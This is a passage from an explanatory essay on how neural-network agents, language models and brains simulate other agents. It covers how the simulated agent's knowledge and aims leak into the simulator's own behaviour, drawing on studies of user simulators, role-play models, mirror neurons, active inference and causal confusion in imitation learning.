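which is large when the network considered the action unlikely. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, normally reduces such an error by adjusting the weights a little at a time. SOM leaves the weights alone and adjusts the goal estimate:

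*h* ← *h* − 0.1 · ∂*L*/∂*h*.

The agent usually repeats this ten times after each move. It then picks the goal with the largest number in *h*, enters it as the other player's goal in acting mode, and samples its own action from the result.

Gradient descent can't directly adjust a choice among separate goals, so during the updates the network receives a smooth random approximation to such a choice. The network's memory also changes each time it runs, so Raileanu and colleagues restore it to its earlier state before each of the ten attempts. Otherwise, one observed move would count as ten. The weights change only at the end of a game, when ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts them according to the agent's own reward, so watching the other player never trains the agent to copy it.

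The researchers compared SOM with three baselines. The first had no model of the other player, the second had an extra output that predicted the other player's next action, and the third used a separate network for that prediction and passed the network's internal state to the policy. They also trained an agent that knew the other player's true goal, to show how well an agent would do with a perfect estimate of that goal.

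In the coin game, each player has 10 steps to collect coins of three colours, and each has one colour as its goal. Both receive

*R* = *A*² + *B*² − *C*²,

where *A* and *B* are the numbers of coins the pair collected in the two goal colours and *C* is the number in the third. SOM earned more than all three baselines. The baselines that predicted actions were right about half the time, but they still picked up as many coins of the useless colour as of their partner's. SOM picked up clearly more of its partner's. A forecast of the next step was evidently less useful here than an explicit estimate of the goal.

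In the competitive recipe game, each player needs a set of ingredients, but there are enough for only one of them to finish. A player gains 1 point for finishing and loses 0.1 for each unneeded item. SOM won about 75–80% of games against the baselines, which won 15–20%, but an agent that was given its opponent's goal beat SOM by a large margin. In the door game, one player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to its goal. SOM was again the best of the agents that had to infer the goal, but its lead was smaller than in the recipe game. It could use its own policy to model a partner at the switch only after learning to play both roles itself.

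SOM inferred the correct goal and held that inference until the end in roughly 60–80% of games. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of those correct inferences came within the first five steps. Increasing the number of updates per move from 1 to 5 improved the coin-game reward by 6.9%, while going from 10 to 20 improved it by less than 0.45%.

Within the network, self and other are distinguished only by the order of the two goals in the input and by which grid position is marked as the acting player's. Ordinary code outside the network carries out the action sampled in acting mode and uses the output of modelling mode only to compute an error. If a bug swapped the two goals in acting mode, the agent would adopt the other player's goal as its own. In the recipe game, it would gather its opponent's ingredients. In the coin game, however, the swap would not affect the reward formula, since *A*²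 + *B*² is the same in either order. The fault would therefore be undetectable from the score as long as the goal estimate was correct.

SOM's design also causes some inward leakage. In modelling mode, the network receives the agent's true goal, *g*, as though the other player knew it. The games hide that goal, so the real player can only estimate it, and the estimate is poor early in a game. The agent therefore simulates a better-informed player than the one it faces. Raileanu and colleagues didn't measure how much harm this does, but they suggest that future work relax the assumption that the other player is just like the agent.

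### Failed quarantine in people

People make the same kind of mistake, which Goldman explains as a failure of *quarantine*. To simulate someone, a person has to hold back any of their own beliefs and desires that the other doesn't share. This takes effort, and any they fail to hold back become inputs to the simulation. The resulting errors are *egocentric*, which here means only that people attribute their own view to someone else.

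In the best-known test, a child watches a puppet called Maxi put chocolate in a cupboard and leave. Maxi's mother then moves the chocolate to the fridge. When asked where Maxi will look for it, children under four typically say the fridge, where they know it is. But when researchers track gaze instead of asking a question, infants in their second year look towards the cupboard, so young children's difficulty may lie partly in giving the answer.

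Adults do better but still make mistakes. *Under influence* (De Vignemont and Mercier, 2013) describes a 2003 experiment in which Boaz Keysar and colleagues asked adults to hide an object in a bag without the experimenter's knowledge. The experimenter then told them to move objects around a grid, and some of the instructions fitted the hidden object better than any visible one. Participants frequently reached for the bag, even though the experimenter did not know about the hidden object and so could not have meant it. In another study, business experts failed to discount their own knowledge when predicting the earnings forecasts of less-informed people.

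Psychologists call this the *curse of knowledge*, which *When Knowledge Is a Curse* defines as being biased by one's own knowledge when trying to appreciate a more naive perspective. Mazor et al. note that such biases remain strong even when experimenters tell people to overcome them.

Simulation theorists cite egocentric errors as evidence for their view, but theory-theory can explain them too. A person's theory of minds might include the rule "others think as I do", which saves effort and is usually right. De Vignemont and Mercier also point out that Keysar's participants may simply have looked for the object that best matched the words, without modelling the experimenter at all.

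De Vignemont and Mercier divide simulation into four steps: selecting the inputs, running one's own mental process on them, obtaining an output, and attributing the output to the other person. Egocentric errors enter when people select the inputs. The opposite error, outward leakage, can occur once the process has produced an output, because the simulator now holds a belief that belongs to someone else. The simulator might lose the label that marks whose belief it is, or might keep the label and act on the belief anyway. Better labels would fix only the first problem.

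The evidence for such errors in people is weaker. In one set of experiments, people counting discs on a screen answered slightly more slowly when a figure in the scene could see only some of the discs. They made more mistakes in that case only in the two experiments that also asked them to answer from the figure's viewpoint. In those experiments, they might easily have mixed up the questions under time pressure.

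### Language models that play users

A language model uses the same weights for every person it plays. Companies train chat models to be knowledgeable, cooperative and thorough, but real users are often none of these things. Developers commonly test an assistant by having another language model play the customer, and the test is too easy if the simulated customer has an assistant's habits.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, measured the problem and tried to remove it through training. In one test, a simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. A real user who needed to ask wouldn't know the answer, so the simulator should not give one. GPT-4o, instructed to play a user, stayed in role in only 38.9% of 2,000 such conversations and answered the question in the rest. This is inward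 leakage of both knowledge and aims, because the simulated user took on the model's knowledge of the answer and the tendency to give answers that its training had rewarded.

In another test, the assistant fails to answer and suggests a different topic. GPT-4o, simulating the user, stuck to the original request 71.0% of the time. It was also very poor at recognising when a conversation should end. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on all of these measures, so the more capable assistant was not the better simulated user.

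Naous and colleagues then trained a model, UserLM-8b, to play users. They reversed the usual training task on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT, so the model learned to write the user's next message from a short summary of the user's aim and the conversation so far. They also added a token that the model produces when the user would end the conversation. UserLM-8b avoided answering its own question 94.0% of the time and stuck to its request 94.7% of the time.

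They started with a base model, which had learned to continue text but had no assistant training. After the same user training, models that started as assistants were worse at predicting real users' messages, and the larger assistant was a worse starting point than the smaller one. Some of the assistant's habits seem to have survived training on more than a million examples of user behaviour.

The choice of simulator also changed how well the assistant under test scored. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on a set of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. They may be right, but the study didn't run these tasks with real people, and UserLM-8b sometimes invented requirements that were not in the task.

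Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real people. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same customer-service agent that the simulated users faced. They then scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched the people in conversational behaviour, the agent's success rate, and ratings of the service. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

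The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly adapted to the agent's mistakes, whereas real customers objected. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) similarly reports that simulated users were politer than people and asked more questions.

UserLM-8b scored 62.0 in this comparison, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It matched how people reacted to errors better than GPT-4o did (80.0 against 72.4), but matched how they gave out information much less well (50.8 against 84.4). Training on real users' messages may remove some of the assistant's agreeableness without producing a convincing customer. UserLM-8b is also a small model, with 8 billion parameters, and its training conversations were not mainly about changing flights.

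A model's own opinions and values can also affect its simulations. A model playing survey respondents with different politics or tastes should give different answers for each. But Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, cite several studies in which simulated opinions varied less than real ones and drifted towards the model's defaults.

### Language models that play people who know less

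People can only partly pretend not to know something, and language models have the same difficulty on a larger scale because they know much more than most of the people they play. For example, developers use them to play pupils so that trainee teachers and tutoring programs can practise. Each simulated pupil comes with a list of things they understand and things they get wrong. If an answer shows knowledge or reasoning that doesn't fit the list, it fails as a simulation, even if it is correct. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls such knowledge or reasoning *competence leakage*.

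Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested the problem with characters in games. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish that someone has hidden a mirror in the warehouse. A character who doesn't know Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks the character what they said. The language model playing the character can read both the Spanish sentence and a record of which languages the character knows.

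Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact, such as a different object in a different place. Zhang counted how often replies mentioned the hidden fact from their own scene, then subtracted how often they mentioned the twin's, to correct for lucky guesses. This design closely matches the criterion for inward leakage, because only a fact hidden from the character changes between twins.

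Across 11 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), characters used information from speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech they could not hear 72 points more often. When Zhang asked the models separately what the character could understand, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, but the effect was just as large in the scenes they answered correctly. The models could therefore correctly say what a character did not understand but still fail to simulate that ignorance. The hidden facts also affected actions. When characters had to choose between two places to search, changing the secret location from one to the other raised the share who searched the new one by 49 to 63 points.

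Larger models often leaked more. In the Qwen3.5 family, leakage rose from 14 points in the smallest model to 83 in one about ten times its size, perhaps because the larger model could make better use of the hidden sentence. But five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, leaked at 9 points or less and still reported what their characters should know. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked at 26 points, which fell to 3 when Zhang let it reason for longer before answering. The failure is therefore avoidable even in models that use the same weights for every character.

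Good results in one format don't guarantee good results in another. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the record describing the scene. With several such changes together, two of the proprietary models went from almost 0 to 13 and 21 points. A model that reliably separated its own knowledge from a character's should not have been so sensitive to layout. These models may have learned to separate the two only when the input marks the distinction in a familiar way.

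When Zhang filtered the input so that the models saw only what the character could observe, the leak stopped, and characters could still report everything they were entitled to. Cicero's predictions of its rivals' moves relied on the same safeguard. Filtering works here because the secret is in the prompt, where ordinary software can remove it, but filtering can't remove what a model learned in training.

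Lee and colleagues studied that harder case. They had models play survey respondents and rate obscure but real products, substances and organisations from 1 to 7. Each real item had an invented counterpart with a similar name, such as "psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a food supplement. They told the model in the prompt that the respondent had never heard of the item. A model that could set its knowledge aside should have given real and invented items similar ratings.

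When asked directly, the simulated respondents never claimed to know a real item, in 96 questions to each of two models. Their ratings still differed between real and invented items. Across five models, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). Items with a bad record showed almost no difference on average, because hazardous household chemicals scored 0.57 points below their counterparts while companies with a poor record scored 0.63 above theirs. Lee and colleagues suggest that two things leak into the ratings: the model's information about an item, which can raise or lower the rating, and a signal that the item is real, which raises it. The questions in the chemicals survey were directly about hazards, so specific information had more influence there.

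These effects are modest, and Lee and colleagues had no human ratings to compare them with. A real person who had never heard of either product might also think "psyllium husk" sounded better than "psyllyer humb". But the opposite results for chemicals and companies are hard to explain by the sound of the names alone. Those results also show that asking a simulated person what they know is a poor test of whether the model's own knowledge is affecting the simulation.

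Removing all knowledge would not produce a realistic novice either, because real people know some things and make characteristic mistakes about others. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models can reproduce many typical human mistakes but usually make them less often than people do. It proposes adding a supervisor model that estimates how likely someone with a given background is to know a fact. If the estimate is 30%, the supervisor would let the simulated person use the fact 30% of the time.

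## How do brains simulate actions without performing them?

Watching someone pick up a cup activates some of the brain cells that would control the watcher's own hand. In the early 1990s, researchers recording from single cells in macaque monkeys found some that fired both when a monkey grasped an object and when it saw an experimenter do so. These cells, now called *mirror neurons*, were in area F5 of the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Later studies found more in other areas, including the primary motor cortex (M1), which has the strongest direct influence on the muscles.

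Some defenders of simulation theory welcomed mirror neurons as evidence that people understand actions by partly re-enacting them. *Linking differences in action perception with differences in action execution* (2015) notes that scientists still disagree about this after decades of research. Whatever these neurons are for, they fire when a monkey watches an action, even though its own hand stays still.

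### Mirror neurons that reach the spinal cord

Mirror neurons may signal only to other parts of the cortex and have no effect on the muscles. Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009), in *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, tested this by recording from cells in area F5 whose fibres run down towards the spinal cord. They confirmed each cell's type by stimulating the fibres in the brainstem and checking that an impulse travelled back up to the cell.

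The researchers recorded 64 such cells in two macaques. While an experimenter picked up a piece of food between finger and thumb, 14 of the cells fired faster than at rest and 17 fell silent. One monkey, which supplied 53 of the cells, also had electrodes in nine muscles of its arm and hand. After the researchers excluded every session in which those muscles were active, 25 of the remaining 48 cells still responded. Mirror activity therefore enters the pathway to the spinal cord without moving the hand.

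Of the 17 cells that fell silent, 14 fired faster than at rest when the monkey grasped the food. Their firing rate therefore distinguishes acting from watching, which an ordinary mirror neuron's rate may not. Kraskov and colleagues speculate that the silence helps hold back the monkey's own movements. If so, it seems to hold back hand movements in general rather than the particular movement the monkey sees, since adult macaques rarely imitate and many of the cells also fell silent when the experimenter mimed a grasp without food or reached into a bowl whose sides hid the grasp.

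F5 can't be the whole explanation, because it supplies only about 4% of the fibres that run from the frontal lobe to the spinal cord, while M1 supplies about half. Vigneswaran, Philipp and colleagues recorded 132 M1 output cells in two macaques and classified 65 as mirror neurons (*M1 Corticospinal Mirror Neurons and Their Role in Movement Suppression*, 2013). When the monkey watched a grasp, 38 of these fired faster than at rest and 27 slowed down or stopped. All 65 fired faster when the monkey itself grasped.

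The firing rates of the 38 cells that sped up rose much less when the monkey watched than when it acted. In one monkey, their average rise above the resting rate was 17% of the maximum during observation and 64% during the monkey's own grasp. In the other monkey, the figures were 44% and 60%. In F5, by contrast, cells of this type were about equally active during observation and action. During observation, then, the activity seems to be nearly at full strength in the premotor cortex but weaker by the time it leaves M1. Vigneswaran and colleagues conclude that the signal reaching the spinal cord may be too weak to move the hand.

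Some of the signal probably still reaches the nerve cells that drive the muscles. In one monkey, the researchers tested 34 mirror neurons for direct connections to the nerve cells that drive the hand muscles, and found them in five. During observation, two of the five fired more slowly and three fired faster. No known mechanism blocks these connections at their far end, so the three probably pushed their targets slightly towards firing. If so, the brain doesn't fully disconnect the muscles while the monkey watches, and the hand stays still because the total push is too small.

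That explanation may be too simple. *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex* (2020) reports that some output cells speed up and others slow down during real movements too, so the pattern of activity may matter as well as the total. We would also expect a weaker signal during watching than during a grasp even if nothing were holding the movement back, because many cells respond to grasping but not to watching. The cells that drop below their resting rate during watching are better evidence of active restraint. In *Corticospinal mirror neurons*, Kraskov, Philipp and colleagues (2014) argue that inhibition must be involved because the monkeys switch so smoothly between acting and watching. But the researchers only recorded the cells and did not switch the silent ones back on to see whether the hand would move.

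### Cortex or spinal cord?

The spinal cord could also help prevent movement. Vigneswaran and colleagues cite a finding that metabolic activity in a monkey's spinal cord falls when the monkey observes an action. This might reflect inhibition within the cord or simply less input from the cortex.

In *Balancing the excitability of M1 circuitry during movement observation without overt replication*, Arias, Robles-García and colleagues (2014) tried to separate the two possibilities in experiments with 66 people. Participants watched videos of a finger lifting while a magnetic pulse over M1 made their own finger muscles twitch. The size of the twitch shows how excitable the whole route from cortex to muscle is at that moment. The twitches were smaller half a second into the on-screen movement than at its start.

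The researchers then stimulated the route electrically at the base of the skull, below the cortex. These responses did not shrink, so the drop must have come from the cortex, though only seven people were tested this way. Expecting a movement had already made the spinal cord more excitable, and it stayed that way, perhaps so that the watcher could respond quickly. A test with paired magnetic pulses showed that one kind of excitation within M1 increased at the same moment as the drop, so M1 seems to have been more active internally while sending out less.

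*Human primary motor cortex is both activated and stabilized during observation* (2014) found a similar mixture using magnetic recordings of brain activity. Some rhythms weakened while people watched a hand action, a sign that the motor cortex is active. At about the same time, the cortex and the muscles became more closely synchronised, a sign that the cortex is stable. The synchrony peaked about half a second after the action began.

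These results conflict with others in two ways. Earlier experiments generally found that watching a movement makes the route from cortex to muscle more excitable, but Arias and colleagues found the reverse. Timing may explain this, since some of the earlier increases came about 200 milliseconds after the start of the movement. The spinal cord findings are harder to reconcile, because the cord's activity falls in monkeys while its excitability stays high in people. Both findings could be right, since the two studies used different species and measures.

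The drop in the cortex also came too late to fully explain why the watchers' fingers stayed still. Some videos showed a movement that lasted only 200 milliseconds and ended well before the twitches were clearly smaller. Something else must have kept the fingers still during the movement, and the weak output seen in monkeys is a plausible explanation.

### Compulsive imitation

In 1986, the French neurologist François Lhermitte and colleagues described patients with frontal lobe damage who copied an examiner's gestures without being asked. When the examiner asked why, the patients tended to answer that they thought they were supposed to. They may have misunderstood what the examiner wanted and imitated deliberately, so the copying may not be outward leakage, even though it looks like it because the patients carried out actions they saw.

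One way to distinguish the two is to tell the person to stop copying. In 1998, Shimomura and Mori reported that some people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the frontal lobes, kept copying after doctors had told them not to, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

Lhermitte thought that the frontal lobes normally restrain automatic responses to whatever a person sees, and that damage releases those responses. Some of his patients also used any object within reach, for example by pouring and drinking water because a jug and a glass stood in front of them. Objects have no intentions to simulate, so the damage seems to weaken a general brake on action, much like the one Kraskov and colleagues suspect in F5, rather than a barrier that only separates other people's actions from one's own.

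### One model for acting and watching

In *Action understanding and active inference*, Friston, Mattout and Kilner (2011) offer a theory of how the brain could use the same machinery to act and to understand others' actions. In active inference, the brain predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors, either by changing the prediction or by moving the body so that the prediction comes true.

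*Reflections on agranular architecture* (Shipp, Adams and Friston, 2013) describes a theory in which the motor cortex sends predictions rather than commands, and reflexes in the spinal cord carry them out. To raise a hand, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised hand, which come from *proprioception*, the sense of where the parts of the body are. The prediction is wrong while the hand is still down, so the reflexes contract the muscles until the sensations match it.

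How strongly an error acts depends on its *precision*, the reliability that the brain assigns to that signal. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, compare precision to a volume control. In simplified form,

weighted error = Π × (sensed position − predicted position),

where Π is the precision. Suppose the brain predicts that the wrist is bent by 30 degrees, and it is actually straight. With Π at 1, the weighted error has a size of 30, and the reflex bends the wrist. With Π at 0.01, the size is 0.3, and almost nothing happens.

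According to *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026), a person watching someone else act makes all the same predictions as when acting, including predictions about their own body. The brain then lowers the precision of the bodily signals, which gives the resulting errors too little weight to move the muscles or change the prediction. It does not lower the precision of what the person sees and hears, so errors there can still correct its guess about what the other person is doing.

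Friston and colleagues showed with computer simulations of handwriting that one model can both produce a movement and recognise it when someone else makes it. The scheme can therefore work, but brains may do something else, and recordings from monkeys fit it only in part. If the outgoing predictions are the same for acting and watching, the cells that carry them should be about equally active in both cases. Many cells in F5 are, but the output of M1 is much weaker during observation, and some of its cells reverse their response. The theory could accommodate this if turning down the bodily signals also weakened the output of M1. However, the theory would then have been adjusted to fit the drop, so the drop would be little evidence for it.

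### Whose feeling is it?

People also simulate feelings, which raises a different difficulty. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2026) divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex and striatum, and a part whose circuits are largely innate, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part produces basic reactions and drives, such as fear of spiders or pleasure in a friend's happiness.

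When someone sees a colleague shouting, recognising the colleague's anger briefly activates the watcher's own concept of anger and sends a faint anger signal to the innate circuits. These circuits should react differently depending on whether the watcher or the colleague is angry. But the cortex learns its concepts from experience, so genes can't specify which pattern of activity will represent "my colleague is angry". The innate circuits therefore need another way to distinguish a simulation of someone else's feeling from the watcher's own feeling.

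Byrnes first proposed that brains use location to distinguish a person's own feelings from their simulations of other people's feelings. On this view, the brainstem tracks the point in space where attention is centred. When a person attends to their own feelings, that point lies in their own body, and when they think about a colleague's anger, it lies where the colleague is. An anger signal that arrives while attention is outside the body would therefore be about someone else. An innate detector for faces and voices would help the brainstem distinguish the colleague's feelings from the person's own feelings about the colleague.

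An absent person has no obvious location, and Byrnes could only guess that people imagine the person somewhere in front of them. In September 2024 he withdrew the proposal. He still thought that the brainstem tracks a centre of attention, but he no longer thought that it uses this to identify simulated feelings.

Byrnes's later account, revised in May 2026, relies on shifts of attention and on control over when the brain learns. Innate detectors for other people, which respond to things like faces and voices, trigger what he calls the *social attention reflex*. This reflex pulls attention towards the other person and away from the watcher's own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Through learning, just thinking of someone can come to trigger it too.

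Normally, a person's active feeling concepts have to match the signals from their body. During the reflex, they only have to fit the person's other thoughts, which are now about the colleague. If the colleague seems stressed, the concept of stress becomes active even though the person watching is calm.

The innate circuits still have to recognise that this pattern means stress. Byrnes suggests that the brain contains predictors that learn which concepts go with which bodily states. He compares them to the simple classifiers that researchers train to read a neural network's internal activity. The predictors learn only while a person is attending to their own body. At other times they still produce outputs, but their learning rate is zero.

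A toy calculation shows why that matters. Let *x* be the strength of the stress concept, *t* the person's actual stress and *w* the predictor's weight, so that the predicted stress is *wx*. After each experience, the weight changes by

η(*t* − *wx*)*x*,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose that experience of the person's own stress has brought *w* to 1. The person now calmly watches a stressed colleague, so *x* is 1 and *t* is 0. With η at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.9, and after ten such moments it is about 0.35. The predictor has become worse at reading other people, and it also underestimates the person's own stress. With η at zero during these moments, the weight stays at 1.

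The last component is a gate that opens only during the social attention reflex. A stress signal that passes through it indicates to the innate circuits that someone else seems stressed. Further circuits then determine the reaction. In Byrnes's sketch, signs of a friend's pleasure feel good and signs of an enemy's pleasure feel bad, so the same mechanism can produce compassion or spite.

This is Byrnes's hypothesis. He is sure about the innate detectors, fairly confident about reading simulated feelings, and considers the circuit for compassion and spite speculative. He doesn't know which cells produce the reflex, but he suspects they are in the hypothalamus. Researchers might be able to find them by tracing where the brain's innate face detector sends its signals.

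In the discussion of the article, one reader objected that the thought "she's happy" may have too little in common with feeling happy for a predictor trained on one to work on the other. Byrnes replied that the two only need to overlap, just as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" both involve the concept of juggling. That may be enough, but nobody has measured how much overlap his predictors would need. Byrnes also argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains can easily attach different feelings to somewhat similar situations, so empathy doesn't follow automatically. This is partly why his account needs special control over learning.

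The account also covers only feelings. To work out whether a colleague can see the moon, a person has to simulate the colleague's view, and the social attention reflex doesn't label that simulation. Byrnes thinks innate circuits couldn't use the information anyway, because they have no concept of a moon.

### What artificial agents can borrow

Artificial agents could use a gate at the output, as the motor system seems to, but it would have to be stricter. A monkey's brain can simulate a grasp at reduced strength because a weak signal doesn't move the hand. Software that samples actions according to their probabilities has no such threshold, so if damping cuts the probability of performing a simulated action from 64% to 17%, the agent will still perform it about one time in six. The INTERACT driving planner avoids this by completely discarding its predictor's prediction for its own car.

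The cells that stop firing during observation, and the reflex in Byrnes's account, both indicate when a simulation concerns someone else. An artificial agent sometimes needs no special mechanism to label its simulations this way. In a search tree, or in Raileanu and colleagues' Self Other-Modeling, ordinary code starts each simulation and can record which agent is being simulated. A language model, however, may start predicting a user's reaction during its normal processing, with no separate step that the code could label.

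Self Other-Modeling also gates learning, because the network's weights stay fixed while the agent infers the other player's goal. The toy calculation suggests that such a gate prevents copying and, in agents that use the same internal signals for themselves and others, also stops errors about others from corrupting what those signals mean for the agent itself.

A person's muscles and organs send signals only to that person's brain, so the brain can switch between self and other by turning those signals up or down. Many artificial agents have no such private channel to adjust. A chat model, for example, receives its own words and everyone else's as tokens in one sequence.

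A gate modelled on the motor system also wouldn't stop a simulated agent's aims from leaking into the AI's own decisions. The monkey recordings cover movements lasting about a second and don't show how an animal avoids adopting the goals of those it watches. In the earlier example, the self-driving car failed to restore its own penalty for waiting, then used its own planner to decide to pull out. A gate that blocked only simulated actions would let that decision through.

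## What goes wrong when a model trained to predict agents is made to act?

The planners and brains described so far simulate another agent to inform a separate choice of their own, but a language model trained only to predict text makes no such choice. Software that runs the model as an agent deliberately uses the simulated decision as the action. Even if the model predicts its training data perfectly, it may then treat its own actions as evidence of facts it never observed, or choose as though someone less capable will make its later decisions.

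### The simulator view

The idea that language models simulate agents owes much to *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous researcher janus published in 2022. It compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern how a person moves but don't have the person's goals. Similarly, a model's learned rules for continuing text can produce a character who wants something, without the model wanting it. The essay calls the model a *simulator* and its characters *simulacra*.

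One model can produce characters with opposite aims and drop any of them when the scene changes. The essay's *prediction orthogonality thesis* holds that a predictive model can simulate agents with any aims, including hostile ones, and any level of skill up to the model's own limit. Better prediction doesn't necessarily produce more skilful characters, because an accurate prediction of a poor chess player includes the mistakes. The essay also argues that predictive training gives a model no incentive to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, because the model learns from text that already exists and training doesn't score the consequences of what it generates.

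*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims, more narrowly, that a language model predicting the next word sometimes infers part of what the writer believes, wants and intends, and that this inference then shapes the text it generates. To test this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, whom the text doesn't identify. After Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. Starting the network with the average activity for one kind of author made it generate that author's statements 89% of the time.

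One objection to the simulator view is that the word "simulate" suggests a model that works through the writer's thoughts in order. Defenders reply that "simulation" refers to generating text token by token, not to how the network computes each token. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objects that prediction can require more skill than the writer had. Someone can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model must factorise the product, which is much harder than multiplying.

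The simulated agents can also be incoherent. In an example from Andreas, a model wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then that she had always made it for them when they were a child. Today's chat models have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which scores what they generate, so the argument about incentives no longer fully applies to them.

Andreas also notes that a person who writes that rutabagas are sentient presumably believed it beforehand, whereas a model may pick the word "sentient" by chance and then have to continue as a person with that belief would. This does no harm in fiction, because the model's words determine what the character believes. It causes trouble when the words are about something the model's choice can't determine.

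### Observation and intervention

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a game to explain the problem in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize. Suppose an expert with inside information opens the right box 90% of the time. (In the paper, the expert is always right.) A model learns to predict the expert from records of many games that leave out the inside information.

If the model sees the expert choose box 1, it should assign a probability of 0.9 to the prize being there, because the expert's knowledge influenced the choice. Now suppose the model has to choose instead. It can't tell which box the expert would open, so it gives each a probability of 0.5, and a random draw selects box 1. The draw didn't depend on where the prize was, so the probability that box 1 holds it is still 0.5. But the model's input shows that someone chose box 1, just as it did when the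 expert was choosing, so the model assigns 0.9.

An action that the model selects without the expert's information is an *intervention*, written do(*a*). Let *θ* be the location of the prize, *a* the chosen box and *o* whatever the model observes afterwards. If the expert made the choice, the correct belief is

P(*θ* | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(*θ*) · P(*a* | *θ*) · P(*o* | *θ*, *a*).

If the model made it, the correct belief is

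P(*θ* | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(*θ*) · P(*o* | *θ*, *a*).

The second formula lacks P(*a* | *θ*), the probability that the expert would choose this box given where the prize is. An agent can therefore learn from the results of its own action but not from having chosen it.

Suppose that before the box opens, the model receives a clue that is right 80% of the time, and the clue points to box 2. The probability that the prize is in box 1 should fall to

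(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

The model that started from 0.9 instead gets

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

If the model can still switch boxes, following the clue would win the prize in 80% of games. If a model makes this mistake and picks the box to which it assigns a higher probability of holding the prize, it never switches, so it wins only half the time.

This error is called *auto-suggestive delusion*. The interactive POMDP planner avoids it because its belief update includes the probability of the other agent's action but not the probability of its own. Brains may have a related safeguard. Ortega and colleagues point out that the motor system sends the senses a copy of each command, which helps the brain distinguish the effects of its own movements from outside events and may explain why people can't tickle themselves.

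The error can grow when an agent acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The imitated expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, picking a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss should then multiply those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in a machine each time it plays it and loses.

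In one run of 20 rounds, the model picked the same wrong machine 19 times, although that machine paid out only five times. Two of three such runs settled on a wrong machine. In three runs that treated the model's choices as interventions, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end. Six runs are weak evidence on their own, but the arithmetic explains the difference.

Language models face the same problem because their output becomes part of their input. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" when it has too little information to identify a research paper's author. In its training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was. The model may therefore treat its guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and elaborate on the mistake. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't help, because this inference is correct for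 the people who wrote the text.

Role labels identify the model's own words, but they don't by themselves stop the model from treating those words as evidence. If knowledgeable people wrote the assistant's messages in the training conversations, the model will learn that the assistant's statements are good evidence. This error becomes negligible when the model can see most of what the person it imitates could see.

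### Expecting a worse player to take over

Douglas and colleagues identified a related fault, *predictor-policy incoherence*, which concerns the agent's future choices rather than hidden facts. In their example game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they pick later. Every other sequence loses.

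Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Players who start with a diamond win a quarter of their games, because they still have to pick two more diamonds by luck, while those who start with a heart win half. So only a third of the winners started with a diamond. If software uses the model to predict a winning player's first move and then plays that move, it will play a diamond only a third of the time.

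The model usually avoids picking a diamond first, because the random players usually didn't follow a first diamond with two more. This is a correct prediction about the random players but a bad choice for the model. After a first diamond, the model would always pick two more and win, since every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way. In general, a model with this fault avoids plans that need several good moves in a row.

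Both faults resemble outward leakage, because something that belongs to the simulated agent affects the model's own actions. In auto-suggestive delusion this is knowledge the simulated expert would have had, and in predictor-policy incoherence it is the poor play expected of the simulated agent later.

### Training on the model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on records of its own play can correct both faults. In the card game, the new records show that the model always wins after starting with a diamond. Each round of retraining then doubles the odds of a diamond over a heart:

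| Games the model has learned from | Probability that it starts with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players' games | 1/3 | 67% |
| Its own, after one retraining | 1/2 | 75% |
| Its own, after two | 2/3 | 83% |
| Its own, after three | 4/5 | 90% |

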